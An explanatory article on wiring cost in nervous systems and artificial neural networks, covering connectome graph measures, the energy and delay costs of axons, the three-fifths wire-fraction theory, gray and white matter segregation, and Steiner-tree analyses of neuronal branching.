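# Wiring Cost, Modularity and Scaling in Brains and Artificial Neural Networks

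## What does wiring cost, and what is a scaling law?

Wiring cost is the space, material, energy and delay that a network's connections require. The idea comes from the study of nervous systems, where every connection is a living fibre that takes up space, uses energy and takes time to carry a signal. Computer chips have a similar cost. The idea also applies, more loosely, to artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. Their connections are numbers stored in memory, and moving those numbers takes energy. In all these cases the cost rises as the network grows, and researchers describe the rise with scaling laws, which are formulas for how fast one quantity changes as another increases.

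### Nerve cells and maps of their connections

A neuron, or nerve cell, has a cell body and two kinds of branching fibre. The dendrites collect signals from other neurons. The axon, usually a single fibre that divides many times, carries the neuron's signal away as brief electrical pulses called action potentials, or spikes. A synapse is the junction where an axon meets another cell, most often at a dendrite. A spike arriving there releases a chemical that changes the receiving cell's voltage.

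The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal inferred most of this from dead, stained tissue. In his Nobel lecture, *The structure and connexions of neurons*, Ramón y Cajal (1906) put the separateness of nerve cells first among his conclusions. That claim underlies any discussion of wiring cost, because if each neuron is a distinct unit, the body has to build and maintain each link between two neurons, and an anatomist can count and measure the links.

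Gray matter, which makes up the cerebral cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet), contains cell bodies, dendrites, synapses and local axons. White matter contains bundles of long-range axons, many wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals. Delgado-García (2015), in *Cajal and the Conceptual Weakness of Neural Sciences*, recounts that Cajal distinguished neurons with short axons that stay within the gray matter from those with long axons that make up the white matter and the nerves.

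A connectome is a map of the connections in a nervous system, drawn either between neurons or between brain regions. To make a neuron-level connectome, researchers cut tissue into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each fibre to its synapses. To make a region-level connectome, they usually scan a whole brain with magnetic resonance imaging and infer the course of large fibre bundles between areas. A single connection in a region-level map may represent many axons. In *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome*, Budd and Kisvárday (2012) warn against using the term loosely, because only electron microscopy confirms that a synapse exists, and other methods infer it from two fibres lying close together.

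### Networks as graphs

Either kind of map reduces to a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. In a neuron-level map the nodes are neurons and the edges are synaptic connections. In a region-level map the nodes are areas and the edges are fibre bundles. (Some studies draw an edge wherever the activity of two areas rises and falls together. An edge of that sort is a statistical relation, and it has no wire of its own to measure.)

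A toy network with six nodes is enough to define the usual measurements. Nodes A, B and C form one triangle, nodes D, E and F form another, and an edge joins C to D.

- Connection density is the fraction of possible edges that exist. Six nodes allow 15 pairs, and the toy network has 7 edges, so its density is 7/15, or 0.47.
- Path length is the smallest number of edges between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. From A to B takes one step and from A to F takes three; the average is 1.8.
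- Clustering is the chance that two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other. For A it is 1, since B and C share an edge. For C, only one of the three pairs of neighbours does, which gives 1/3. The average over all six nodes is 0.78.
- A module is a group of nodes with many connections among themselves and few to the rest. Each triangle is one.
- A hub is a node with unusually many edges. C and D have three each where the others have two, which makes them hubs in a very small way.

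Path length in this sense is the number of steps in a route, regardless of distance. Budd and Kisvárday show with a four-node example that the route with the fewest steps can differ from the one with the least wire. This distinction matters throughout the study of wiring because a long axon that saves two steps may be worthwhile for communication but wasteful of material.

Real nervous systems are far sparser than the toy example. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, analysed 127,978 neurons and about 2.6 million connections in the brain of an adult fruit fly, counting only connections with at least five synapses. The density is 0.00016, so roughly one in 6,000 possible connections exists. Even so, most pairs of neurons are linked by a route that follows the direction of the signals, with an average length of only 4.4 steps.

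A small-world network combines short paths with high clustering. One can be made by adding a few long-range connections to a network whose nodes connect only to their near neighbours. The original network has high clustering, but crossing it takes many steps. The new connections act as shortcuts for all the nodes nearby, so the average path length drops steeply while clustering hardly changes. In the fly, Lin and colleagues measured a clustering of 0.046, against 0.0003 in a random graph of the same density, with paths barely longer than the random graph's. They combined the two comparisons into a "small-worldness" coefficient of 141, against 3.2 for the roundworm *C. elegans*, and read the high value as a sign of highly effective communication.

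Much of that gap arises because clustering in a random graph is about equal to the graph's density, so a sparser network is compared with a lower baseline. *Small-worldness favours network inference in synthetic neural networks* reports a density of 0.05 and a clustering of 0.28 for the worm, mapped as 277 neurons. At that density, even perfect clustering would be only 20 times the random baseline. The coefficient shows that both animals have small-world networks, but it is little help in judging which network communicates better.

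The random graph in this comparison is a null model, a randomised network that keeps chosen features of the real one and is used to test whether the other features matter. A common null model keeps each node's number of edges but shuffles which nodes those edges connect. For example, a ring of six nodes with one edge across the middle has the same edge counts as the toy network but no triangles. The number of edges at each node therefore does not by itself explain the toy network's triangles.

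This null model has a weakness when applied to brains. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework for brain network exploratory analysis* (2021) explains that the shuffled networks have many times more long-distance connections than any real brain, and a far greater total wire length. A brain may look special merely because its wires are short, since neurons that sit close together tend to share neighbours and so form triangles. Lin and colleagues therefore built a second null model in which the chance of a connection depends on the distance between two neurons. The real fly brain still had higher clustering than this model. Their model used only two distance zones, and a finer one might explain more, but short wires alone do not seem to account for the clustering.

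### The four costs of a connection

Cajal proposed in 1899 that three laws of economy govern the shape of nerve cells. Under the law of space, cells and fibres pack together without gaps. Under the law of matter, an axon may sprout from a dendrite instead of the cell body if the dendrite is better placed for reaching the axon's target. Under the law of time, pathways are as short as possible. Cajal did not quantify these laws, and a short path saves matter as well as time, so it is often impossible to tell from anatomy alone which law is at work. He did see that the laws could conflict, and Budd and Kisvárday quote his remark that some cells end up "sacrificing economy of matter in favor of economy of time".

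Energy is missing from Cajal's list. Adding it gives four costs: volume, material and upkeep, the energy of signalling, and delay.

Volume is the easiest cost to calculate. An axon is roughly a cylinder, so its volume grows in proportion to its length and to the square of its diameter. Suppose every neuron in the human cortex had a separate axon to every other neuron, each 5 centimetres long and a very thin 0.3 micrometres in diameter. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives the cortex 16.34 billion neurons. Rounding to 16 billion gives about 2.6 × 10²⁰ connections, counting A to B and B to A separately because an axon from A to B does not carry signals back. Each axon would fill about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ cubic metres, and all of them together would fill about 900,000 cubic metres, a cube nearly 100 metres on a side. An actual brain takes up a little over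 a litre. The true figure would be even larger, because a 5-centimetre axon would reach almost none of its targets in a cube that size.

This calculation overestimates the wire needed, because real axons branch and many targets share one trunk. Suppose instead that each neuron sent out a single axon that ran from one target to the next in steps of about 30 micrometres, roughly the spacing of neurons in the cortex. Each axon would be 480 kilometres long, and together they would fill about 540 cubic metres. Sharing cuts the wire more than a thousandfold, but its volume is still about 400,000 times that of a brain. A cortex of this size therefore has to be sparsely connected. Each neuron receives thousands of synapses, so it gets direct input from fewer than one in a million of the others.

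The second cost is material and upkeep, which a fibre requires even when it is silent. The cell has to make the membrane and its contents, and molecular pumps have to hold a steady voltage across the membrane so that the fibre is ready to fire. The brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and closer to 50% in infants, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). White matter makes up about half of the human brain's volume but uses less energy than gray matter, according to *Making BREAD*, a review of brain-inspired designs for AI, because its insulated axons have few of the channels through which charged particles leak.

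Signalling is the third cost. Each spike lets charged particles flow through the membrane, and the pumps then use energy to push them back. A longer or thicker axon has more membrane, so each spike uses more energy. In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), Attwell and Laughlin added up these flows for rodents and predicted that spikes take 47% of the signalling energy, the effects of the transmitter chemical on receiving cells 34%, and maintaining the resting voltage 13%.

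Levy and Calvert (2021) divided the energy use of human cortex differently, into computation, meaning the combining of incoming signals within a neuron, and communication, meaning spikes and the release of transmitter. They estimated that computation uses about 0.1 watts and communication about 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites this figure as the reason brains compress what they send.

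The ratio of 35 is an estimate built from many separate quantities, and it depends on what counts as computing. In the rodent budget, comparing the energy used for spikes with the energy used for their effects on receiving cells gives a ratio below 1.5. The two ratios cover different species and categories, so the gap between them doesn't show that either is wrong. In both, sending signals takes more energy than combining them. The difference is larger in chips. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites a case in which fetching two numbers from memory takes about 64,000 times the energy of adding them.

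The fourth cost is delay, the time a signal takes to arrive. At half a metre per second, a plausible speed for a thin axon without myelin, a spike needs 100 milliseconds to cover 5 centimetres. At 5 metres per second it needs 10. A thicker axon carries signals faster because it offers less resistance to the current inside it. Without myelin, however, speed grows only with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed takes four times the diameter and sixteen times the volume for the same length. An axon with myelin gains more speed from the same increase in thickness, but the body also has to build the insulation. Faster signalling uses more energy as well, and *How axon and dendrite branching are guided by time, energy, and spatial constraints* treats that trade-off as one of the forces that shape a neuron's branches.

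Most studies cannot measure all four costs, so they use total connection length instead. This is a reasonable proxy when the fibres have similar thickness, but not when thickness varies, because a thick axon and a thin one of equal length differ greatly in volume and in how fast they conduct signals.

### Power laws and the two kinds of scaling law

In the all-to-all cortex the number of connections grows with the square of the number of neurons: twice the neurons, four times the pairs. This is a power law, a relation of the form

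y = a·x^b

where x and y are the two quantities, a is a constant that depends on the units, and b is the scaling exponent. The exponent carries most of the interest. If b is 1, y keeps pace with x. If b is 2, a tenfold increase in x brings a hundredfold increase in y. With an exponent of 1.2, a tenfold increase in x multiplies y by about 16, so y takes up a growing share of the whole; white matter gains on gray matter in this fashion as brains get bigger. An exponent below 1 means that y falls behind. The surface of a cube, for instance, grows as its volume to the power 2/3.

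Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into

log y = log a + b·log x

which is the equation of a straight line with slope b. Researchers therefore plot such data on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000). A mouse and an elephant then fit on one chart, and the exponent is the slope of the line through the points.

Many curves that are not power laws look straight on a log-log plot if the data cover a narrow range. Small errors in the slope can also cause large errors in prediction when sizes vary widely. Over a ten-thousandfold range in size, exponents of 1.2 and 1.3 give predictions that differ by a factor of 2.5.

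Neuroscientists and AI researchers use the term "scaling law" differently. An anatomical scaling law relates two quantities measured across brains, such as white matter volume and gray matter volume. Each data point is typically a species. Researchers cannot set a species' brain size and observe how other quantities change. The data points are also not fully independent, because related species resemble each other partly through shared descent.

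A neural scaling law relates an AI model's error to the resources that went into it: the number of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that include its connection strengths), the amount of training data, or the quantity of computation. Each point is a trained model, and the experimenter chose its size. A common form is

error = E + a·x^(−b)

where x is the resource and E is a floor that more of x does not remove. The exponents can be small. If b were 0.08, ten times the resource would cut the error above the floor by about 17%, and halving it would take nearly 6,000 times as much. The values also depend on the design of the model, the data and the training method, so they describe a way of building models as much as they describe the models.

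Anatomical and neural scaling laws share an algebraic form but relate different quantities. The anatomical law does not include how well an animal does anything, so it could hold exactly whether or not larger brains are better. Wire length does not appear in the neural law, so two machines with very different layouts could train the same model to the same error while using very different amounts of energy and time.

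## Why is so much of the cortex wire, and why is white matter separate?

Although each cortical neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, most of the gray matter is fibre. A cubic millimetre of cortex holds roughly 100,000 neurons, a billion synapses and 4 kilometres of axon. In *Wiring Optimization in Cortical Circuits*, Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens (2002) calculated that axons and dendrites should fill three fifths of the tissue for signals to arrive as early as possible. In mice, they measured an average of 58.5%.

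### The three-fifths prediction

The theory concerns neuropil, the tissue other than cell bodies and blood vessels. Chklovskii and colleagues divided it into wire, which is the axons and dendrites, and non-wire. The non-wire parts are boutons (the swellings on an axon that release transmitter), the heads of spines (small knobs on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit), glia (supporting cells) and the fluid between cells. They treated the volume of the non-wire parts as fixed throughout the argument.

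If every axon became thicker at once, signals would travel faster, but because these axons have no myelin, their speed would increase only with the square root of their diameter. The axons would also take up more room. Because they run in all directions, the whole block of tissue would swell, moving its synapses apart and making every axon longer. When axons are very thin, signals travel so slowly that thickening the axons shortens the delay. Once wire fills nearly all the block, axon length grows in direct proportion to diameter, faster than speed does, so further thickening lengthens the delay. The delay is therefore shortest at an intermediate diameter.

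A little algebra finds it. Let V be the volume of the block and φ the fraction of it that is wire.

- The non-wire volume is fixed, so V is proportional to 1/(1 − φ).
- Each axon's length grows with the width of the block, V^(1/3).
- The wire's volume, φV, is proportional to length times diameter squared, so diameter squared is proportional to φ·V^(2/3).
- Delay is length divided by speed, and speed is proportional to the square root of diameter.

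Putting these together gives

delay⁴ ∝ 1 / [φ · (1 − φ)^(2/3)]

and the expression in square brackets is largest when φ = 3/5. Dendrites fit the same calculation. A passive signal fades as it travels along a dendrite, and the distance it covers before fading also grows with the square root of the diameter.

In *Wiring optimization in the brain*, Chklovskii and Stevens had already reached the same fraction by a different argument. They held the delays fixed and asked how many synapses each neuron could have. An extra synapse needs extra wire, which expands the tissue and lengthens the existing wires. Those wires must then be thicker to keep their signals on time, which expands the tissue again. While wire fills less than 60% of the volume, this expansion eventually levels off. At 60% it continues without limit, which Chklovskii and Stevens call the "wiring catastrophe". No amount of added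 volume then makes room for another synapse unless signals slow down or some other constraint is relaxed.

The derivation assumes that the tissue is a uniform mixture, that wires run equally in all directions and by direct routes, and that an axon can change its diameter without changing the electrical properties of its membrane. It also assumes that signal speed grows as the square root of axon diameter. If speed grows as the diameter to some other power q, the best wire fraction is 3q/(2 + q). That gives 50% for q = 0.4 and 69% for q = 0.6, so a modest error in the exponent would change the predicted fraction substantially. For axons with myelin, q is about 1 and the best fraction approaches 100%, much as in white matter.

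### How well the measurements fit

Chklovskii and colleagues measured 12 samples of neuropil from two mice, four from each of three regions. Wire filled 59% of the sample volume in the visual cortex, 62% in the olfactory cortex and 54% in the hippocampus, and none of these figures differed significantly from 60%. Each sample had a volume of only about 16 cubic micrometres, equal to a cube 2.5 micrometres on a side.

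The figure also depends on what counts as wire. The theory leaves out cell bodies and blood vessels, which fill about 17% of mouse neocortex. The wire fraction would be 50% if both were counted as non-wire, and 66% if the cell bodies were counted as wire.

How the tissue is preserved also affects these measurements. The 2002 samples came from chemically fixed brains, and *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation* (Korogod, Petersen and Knott, 2015) found that chemical fixation shrinks mouse cortex by about 30%. It also removes most of the fluid between cells, which filled 2.5% of the chemically fixed tissue and 15.4% of tissue frozen rapidly under high pressure. Axons and dendrites, apparently including their boutons and spines, filled 84% of the fixed tissue and 77% of the frozen tissue, but this difference was not statistically significant,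 with four mice in each group. If the same correction applied to the 2002 samples, their 58.5% would become about 53%.

None of this seriously weakens the claim that the cortex is close to optimal, because delays change little near the optimum. By the formula above, a cortex with 53% or 66% wire would have delays within half a percent of the minimum. Even at 40% or 80% wire, delays would be less than 5% above the minimum. But this also weakens the case that evolution tuned the wire fraction to shorten delays, since an animal some way off the optimum would have had only slightly longer ones. The number of synapses is more sensitive to the wire fraction. In Chklovskii and Stevens's version, a cortex with 40% wire would support 13% fewer synapses per neuron than the best possible, and one with 80% would support 16% fewer.

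### Why long axons leave the gray matter

The three-fifths theory treats a patch of gray matter as if no axons passed through it on their way elsewhere. Neurons do send axons to distant parts of the brain, and these could in principle run straight through local circuits, but in vertebrates most of them leave the gray matter and travel together in white matter. Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, explain this separation by conduction delay.

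Wen and Chklovskii begin with a local network of n neurons in which every axon passes close enough to every dendrite to form a synapse. There are about n² such points, so the volume grows as n² and the width as n^(2/3). They take a millisecond, about the length of a spike, as the longest tolerable local delay. This limits the network to about 10,000 neurons, roughly the number in a cortical column, a vertical cylinder of cortex about half a millimetre across.

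Wiring the ten billion neurons of a human cortex in the same way would produce delays of several seconds. If each neuron instead sends a single long, myelinated axon to another local network, the delay across the brain falls to about 20 milliseconds. In a mouse, the same change cuts the delay from about 50 milliseconds to 0.6. These are order-of-magnitude estimates because Wen and Chklovskii drop constant factors.

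When a long axon crosses a local circuit, it pushes the circuit's neurons apart, and the local delay rises roughly in proportion to the volume of long axons mixed in. Thickening the local wires cannot reduce this delay, because they already have the diameter that minimizes it. But a thicker long axon can make up for a longer route around local circuits, because the speed of a myelinated axon rises in direct proportion to its diameter. It is therefore worth lengthening a long axon to get it out of the gray matter quickly, since this shortens local delays and need not increase the long-range delay.

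Separating white matter also lengthens some local wires, because a neuron beside a bundle of white matter has no neighbours on that side and must reach further in other directions to find the same number of partners. Whether separation is worthwhile depends on how the combined cross-section of all the long axons compares with the cross-section of one local neighbourhood. Mixing the axons in does no more harm than bundling them when their total is much smaller, but some separated design always gives shorter local delays when it is much larger. With axons 1 micrometre wide and a neighbourhood half a millimetre in radius, the changeover comes at around 250,000 neurons. A mouse's neocortex has about ten million, well above that number.

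Ruppin and colleagues in 1993 and Murre and Sturdy in 1995 had tried to explain white matter by the volume of wire alone, but Wen and Chklovskii argue that neither succeeded. They found Murre and Sturdy's volume calculation for a cortex-like sheet inconsistent. Ruppin and colleagues had shown that gray matter takes less space as an outer sheet than as an inner core, but not whether the sheet takes less space than a complete mixture of gray and white matter. Volume may therefore still be part of the reason.

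### A prediction for the thickness of the cortex

Some mixing is unavoidable, because every long axon starts and ends at neurons in the gray matter. Wen and Chklovskii calculated how large a block of gray matter should be before its long axons gather into a bundle. In the best design, the long axons that come from one block have a combined cross-section about equal to that of a local neighbourhood. The width of the block is then

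R ≈ n^(7/9) · d^(5/3) / D^(2/3)

where n is the number of local connections per neuron (counting every place where a synapse could form), d is the diameter of local wires and D that of long axons. Since the gray matter of the neocortex usually contains no visible bundles, Wen and Chklovskii identify R with its thickness. They put in 10,000 local connections and 1 micrometre for both diameters. The formula gives 1.3 millimetres, which they report as about 1 millimetre. Korogod and colleagues measured 1.13 millimetres in fresh slices of mouse cortex.

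Such close agreement is partly luck, because doubling the assumed diameter of local wires would triple the predicted thickness, and the constant that the formula omits could be 2 or a half. The theory is better at explaining several structures at once than at predicting an exact thickness. In the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, neurons have about 1,000 local connections and slightly thinner long axons. For these values, the formula predicts patches of gray matter about 0.3 millimetres across between the fibre bundles, consistent with anatomical measurements in rodents.

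The formula also explains why cortical thickness varies so little between species. Combined with measured trends, such as the growth of white matter with brain size, it predicts that thickness rises as brain volume to the power 4/27, or 0.15. The observed exponent is about 1/9, or 0.11. For a brain a thousand times larger, the predicted cortex is 2.8 times as thick, compared with 2.2 times under the observed trend.

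The shape of small brains is a problem for the theory. When long axons take up little of the gray matter, the best design is a mass of gray matter with branching bundles of white matter running through it, much like the striatum. A thin sheet of gray matter over a white interior becomes optimal only when long axons fill a volume comparable to that of the local circuits, which may be true of large brains. But the mouse has a small brain, and its cortex is still a smooth sheet. Wen and Chklovskii acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that development, or types of connection their model omits, might explain it.

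### Spines instead of wire

A two-component theory cannot explain the composition of the non-wire part of the cortex. Karbowski (2015), in *Cortical Composition Hierarchy Driven by Spine Proportion Economical Maximization*, collected measurements of five components in six mammals and noticed that their average shares are close to powers of one third.

| Component | Mean share of gray matter | Range across species | Nearest power of 1/3 |
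|---|---|---|---|
| Axons | 39% | 28–47% (4 species) | 1/3, or 33% |
| Dendrites | 34% | 31–35% (6 species) | 1/3, or 33% |
| Spines | 9.6% | 4.5–15% (5 species) | (1/3)², or 11% |
| Glia | 11.7% | 8–15.5% (5 species) | (1/3)², or 11% |
| Capillaries | 1.4% | 0.7–2.1% (5 species) | (1/3)⁴, or 1.2% |

The shares show no significant trend with the size of the cortex, which differs almost 5,000-fold between mouse and human. That is suggestive, but a moderate trend could easily be missed with only four to six species, and the pattern is looser than the averages suggest. The share of spines varies threefold, and the powers themselves add up to only 90%. Some entries are also indirect. Karbowski calculated the cat's axon share from a measured length and an assumed diameter of 0.3 micrometres, and a diameter of 0.35 would have raised it from 28% to 38%. *Energy supply per neuron is constrained by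 capillary density* reports a capillary share of 2.2% in mouse gray matter, three times the mouse figure in Karbowski's data.

Axons and dendrites together make up 73% here, well above three fifths. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since Chklovskii and colleagues counted boutons as non-wire, while some anatomists count them as axon. Still, the two theories predict different wire fractions, and each prediction is close to the measurement it is compared with.

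Karbowski's model starts from geometry. A spine synapse can form only where an axon meets a dendrite. If axons fill a fraction x of the tissue and dendrites a fraction y, the chance of finding both at a given spot is xy, and the share of spines is

s = P·x·y

where P is the probability that a spine there is large enough to be stable. With x and y at one third and P near 1, s comes out at about one ninth, so the second power of one third follows almost automatically from the first. Similar rules tie glia to spines, which they supply, and capillaries to glia.

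Karbowski tried several quantities that evolution might have optimised. One rule minimises the volume of wire. Another, "spine economy", maximises the share of spines while penalising their average size, because larger spines use more energy. Both fit the data well. With the same statistical distribution of spine sizes, minimising wire volume gave 40% axons, 34% dendrites, 11% spines, 13% glia and 1.5% capillaries, while spine economy gave 37%, 37%, 11.5%, 12.6% and 1.4%. Karbowski favours spine economy because it fits over a wide range of its adjustable exponent, whereas the wire-volume rule fits only if the relative weight of axons and dendrites is close to one particular value. Both rules also leave some choice in the distribution of spine sizes and the threshold for a stable spine, so a good fit to five shares is less impressive than it sounds.

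In this model, minimising wire length or delay alone produced a cortex with no glia, no capillaries and infinitely large spines. This result can be consistent with the 2002 theory because the two calculations hold different things fixed. Karbowski lets spine size vary, so length or delay can be reduced to zero by making spines larger without limit. Chklovskii and colleagues keep the non-wire parts at the size they have in a real brain. Delay alone evidently cannot explain how big synapses are, but it could still explain how thick the wires are once synapse size is given.

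### What would tell the theories apart

We cannot tell from the measured wire fraction what evolution favoured, even if the fraction is exactly 60%. Selection for short delays, strong signals in dendrites or many synapses would lead to the same optimum, because the same expression governs all three. *Towards comparative theoretical neuroanatomy of the cerebral cortex* also treats the shortest delay and the shortest axons as equivalent goals within gray matter. Chklovskii and colleagues warn that evolution may have optimised some property they did not consider, and that the 60% may be a by-product.

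Karbowski's two rules differ in one testable way. Under spine economy, tissue with smaller spines on average should have a lower P, meaning that a smaller share of the meetings between axons and dendrites produce a spine. Under the wire-volume rule the relation isn't fixed, and for some distributions of spine size it is reversed. Typical values can't distinguish the rules, since the best fits of both put P at around 0.8. Researchers would need to measure average spine size and P together, by electron microscopy, in several cortical areas or species. They would also need to agree on what counts as a meeting. Wen and Chklovskii cite a figure of only 10% to 30% for the share of possible synapses that exist, but that figure counts any place where an axon passes within reach of a dendrite as a possible synapse.

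Karbowski notes that small spines come and go while large ones persist, and takes this as support for spine economy. The support is weak because the model includes a minimum size for a stable spine under every rule.

Researchers could test the delay theory in a similar way within a single brain. If Wen and Chklovskii are right, cortical areas whose neurons have more local connections, or thicker local wires, should be thicker by the amounts their formula gives. Comparing areas within one animal would also avoid the complication of shared descent.

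Whatever evolution was optimising, a wire without myelin must thicken with the square of its length to keep a signal on time, so its volume rises with the fifth power of its length. By the formula Chklovskii and Stevens derived, a rearrangement that required 10% more wire for each synapse would cut the maximum number of synapses per neuron by 38%.

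## Do nerve cells take the shortest branching paths?

Axons and dendrites come fairly close to branching in the pattern that uses the least wire, as might be expected when extra wire is such a burden. Axons reconstructed from cat cortex are roughly a sixth to a third longer in total than they need to be, but the extra length gives their signals shorter routes.

### The least wire that joins a set of points

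The Steiner problem is to find the shortest network that joins a given set of points, with extra branch points allowed. If four points lie at the corners of a square with 100-micrometre sides, joining them along three sides takes 300 micrometres of wire. Adding two branch points inside the square, joined by a short link and each connected to two corners, reduces the total to about 273 micrometres.

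No known method solves the problem exactly for large numbers of points in a reasonable time. But every solution obeys three local rules, which an anatomist can check one junction at a time:

- Every branch point is a two-way split, where one fibre comes in and two leave.
- The three fibres at a split lie in one plane.
- They meet at angles of 120 degrees.

Each fibre can be treated as a string pulling on the junction with the same force. If the pulls don't cancel, moving the junction in the direction of the net pull shortens the network. Three equal pulls cancel only if they lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A three-way split, where four fibres meet, can't be the shortest arrangement because at least two of the fibres must be less than 120 degrees apart, and joining those two into a shared stem for a short distance shortens the network.

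If a cell body sits at one corner of the square and its synapses at the other three, no wiring layout gives both the least wire and the shortest routes from the cell body. Along the Steiner tree, the routes are 115, 158 and 158 micrometres long, an average of 144. A star, with a separate straight fibre to each synapse, has routes of 100, 100 and 141 micrometres, an average of 114, but it needs 341 micrometres of wire, 25% more than the tree.

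### How real axons compromise

In *Neocortical Axon Arbors Trade-off Material and Conduction Delay Conservation*, Budd, Kovács and colleagues (2010) measured this trade-off in 19 axons from the visual cortex of cats. Ten belonged to excitatory spiny cells and nine to inhibitory basket cells. Each axon carried thousands of boutons. Budd and colleagues kept the cell body and boutons in place and used algorithms to reconnect them with either the least wire or the shortest routes.

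The spiny axons were about 16% longer than the least-wire tree, and the basket axons about 32% longer. In both types, the average route from cell body to bouton was about 1.5 times the straight-line distance. In the least-wire trees, it was 2.4 times for spiny cells and 2.9 times for basket cells. Stars would have needed 40 to 50 times as much wire as the real axons.

Saving wire would also make signals' arrival times more variable. Assuming signals travel at a uniform 0.15 metres per second, Budd and colleagues estimated that those in a spiny axon typically arrive within about 5 milliseconds of the time expected for the distance. In the least-wire tree, the spread is more than 20 milliseconds, which is too wide for neurons that depend on signals arriving together.

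The branch points do not follow the Steiner rules either. Only 12% of the splits in spiny axons and 14% of those in basket axons had angles within 10 degrees of 120, and the average angles were about 83 and 86 degrees, respectively. When Budd and colleagues gave the wire-saving algorithm the axons' real branch points as extra points to connect, it produced longer trees.

They then used an algorithm that saves wire while limiting how much longer any route may be than a straight line. Loosening the limit step by step traces a curve from the star to the least-wire tree. Most of the real axons fell on or near this curve, somewhat towards the wire-saving end, whereas randomly connected trees needed 60 to 70 times the minimum wire. In an artificial example with 80 targets, Budd and Kisvárday found that shortening the routes takes little extra wire at first but a great deal as the tree approaches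 a star, so a modest amount of extra wire can save a lot of time.

The basket cells fit less well than the spiny cells. With routes limited to 1.9 times the straight-line distance, the algorithm's trees scored about 0.79 on both wire and route length, where 1 is the best possible. The average basket axon scored lower on both, with 0.76 for wire and 0.66 for route length.

The method may also make axons look more economical than they are, because it assumes that an axon had to reach every one of its boutons. An axon that took detours and formed synapses along them would seem economical, because the method would count those detours as necessary. The least economical axons were in fact those with the largest share of their length in branches without boutons. If some boutons could have been elsewhere without harm, the real excess is larger than measured.

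### Growing a tree with one rule

Cuntz, Forstner and colleagues (2010), in *One Rule to Grow Them All*, used the same compromise to generate artificial dendrites. Their procedure starts with a cell body and a scatter of target points. It then attaches one target at a time, always making the cheapest connection available, where

cost = new wire + bf × length of the route from the cell body

The balancing factor, bf, sets how much weight route length gets relative to wire length. When bf is zero, the procedure produces a minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest tree that branches only at the given points. As bf rises, the tree looks more like a star.

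In the square, the two nearer corners attach to the cell body first. The far corner can then attach through one of them, at a cost of 100 + 200·bf, or directly, at a cost of 141 + 141·bf. The direct connection has the lower cost once bf exceeds 0.71. Cuntz and colleagues needed a bf of about 0.4 to match real insect dendrites, 0.6 for starburst amacrine cells in the retina and 0.85 for granule cells in the hippocampus.

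With a suitable bf, the artificial dendrites resembled real ones in total length, number of branch points and distribution of route lengths. But the modeller must also specify the region the dendrite fills and the density of targets within it, and those choices strongly affect the shape. Cuntz and colleagues also suppressed splits into more than two branches and added small wiggles to make the trees look right. *Dendritic growth and synaptic organization from activity-independent cues and local activity-dependent plasticity* points out that the model generates finished shapes and does not simulate how a dendrite develops.

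The cost rule does not fit every neuron. In *Sloppy morphological tuning in identified neurons of the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion*, trees with balancing factor (bf) values from 0 to 0.6 did not match four neurons from the ganglion that controls the crustacean stomach. The test scattered the targets evenly through an ellipsoid, so either the cost rule or the even scatter could explain the mismatch.

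### Six kinds of branching network

Both models treat a fibre as a line with no thickness. Meng, Piazza and colleagues (2026), in *Surface optimization governs the local design of physical networks*, argue that thickness matters wherever fibres meet. Their sample, listed in the preprint *Surface Optimisation Governs the Local Design of Physical Networks* (2025), included 104 human cortical neurons, three fruit fly neurons, the arteries of the human lung, 29 tropical trees, 28 corals, and five plants of the small weed *Arabidopsis* scanned at ten points in time. Meng and colleagues reduced each shape to a skeleton of thin lines and compared its junctions with the Steiner rules.

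| Network | Two-way splits | Three-way splits | Right-angle sprouts* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 76% | 17% | 18.4% |
| Fruit fly neurons | 92% | 6.5% | 13.8% |
| Blood vessels | 91% | 8.3% | 25.6% |
| Tropical trees | 77% | 18% | 12.9% |
| Corals | 89% | 8.7% | 52.8% |
| *Arabidopsis* | 94% | 4.6% | 11.2% |

*Share of two-way splits at which two of the three links have similar thickness.

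Two-way splits are the most common in all six networks, as the Steiner solution requires, but three-way splits also occur, which the solution rules out. The angles vary widely and do not cluster at the required 120 degrees in any of the networks.

Of the three rules, the flatness rule comes closest to holding. Meng and colleagues measured the solid angle that the three links span, which is 2π for a flat junction. The most common value was below 2π in every network, but closer to it than random branching would produce. Since 2π is the largest possible value, errors in measuring the links' directions would also lower the result.

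An older model minimises the volume of the fibres instead of their length, treating them as simple cylinders. Thick fibres then affect the branching angles more than thin ones, which accounts for some of the variety in angles. But the model still allows only flat, two-way splits.

### Charging for surface

Meng and colleagues propose that branching networks minimize surface area. This is plausible for a neuron, which must build its membrane and use energy to maintain a voltage across it. Physics Today's *The new math of network optimization, courtesy of string theory* (2026) likewise describes the outer surface as often the most resource-intensive part of a nerve cell or tree branch to build. Doubling a cylinder's thickness doubles its surface but quadruples its volume.

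In the model, each link is a tube with a minimum circumference, and the tubes must join smoothly. Finding such a surface with the least area is extremely hard, but string theorists had already developed tools for an equivalent problem. In string theory, moving strings sweep out surfaces that split and merge like tubes. Only the geometry applies to neurons. Physics World's *String-theory concept boosts understanding of biological networks* (2026) explains that the method uses no quantum mechanics.

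The model allows three-way splits. Meng and colleagues placed four end points at the corners of a regular tetrahedron and joined them with tubes of circumference w. Let r be the distance from the centre of the tetrahedron to a corner. When w/r is small, the best surface closely follows the Steiner tree, with two separate two-way splits. As the tubes thicken, the splits move closer together, and at w/r ≈ 0.83 they merge into one three-way split. At that ratio, the link between the two Steiner branch points would be 0.21r long, which is shorter than the tube's diameter of about 0.26r.

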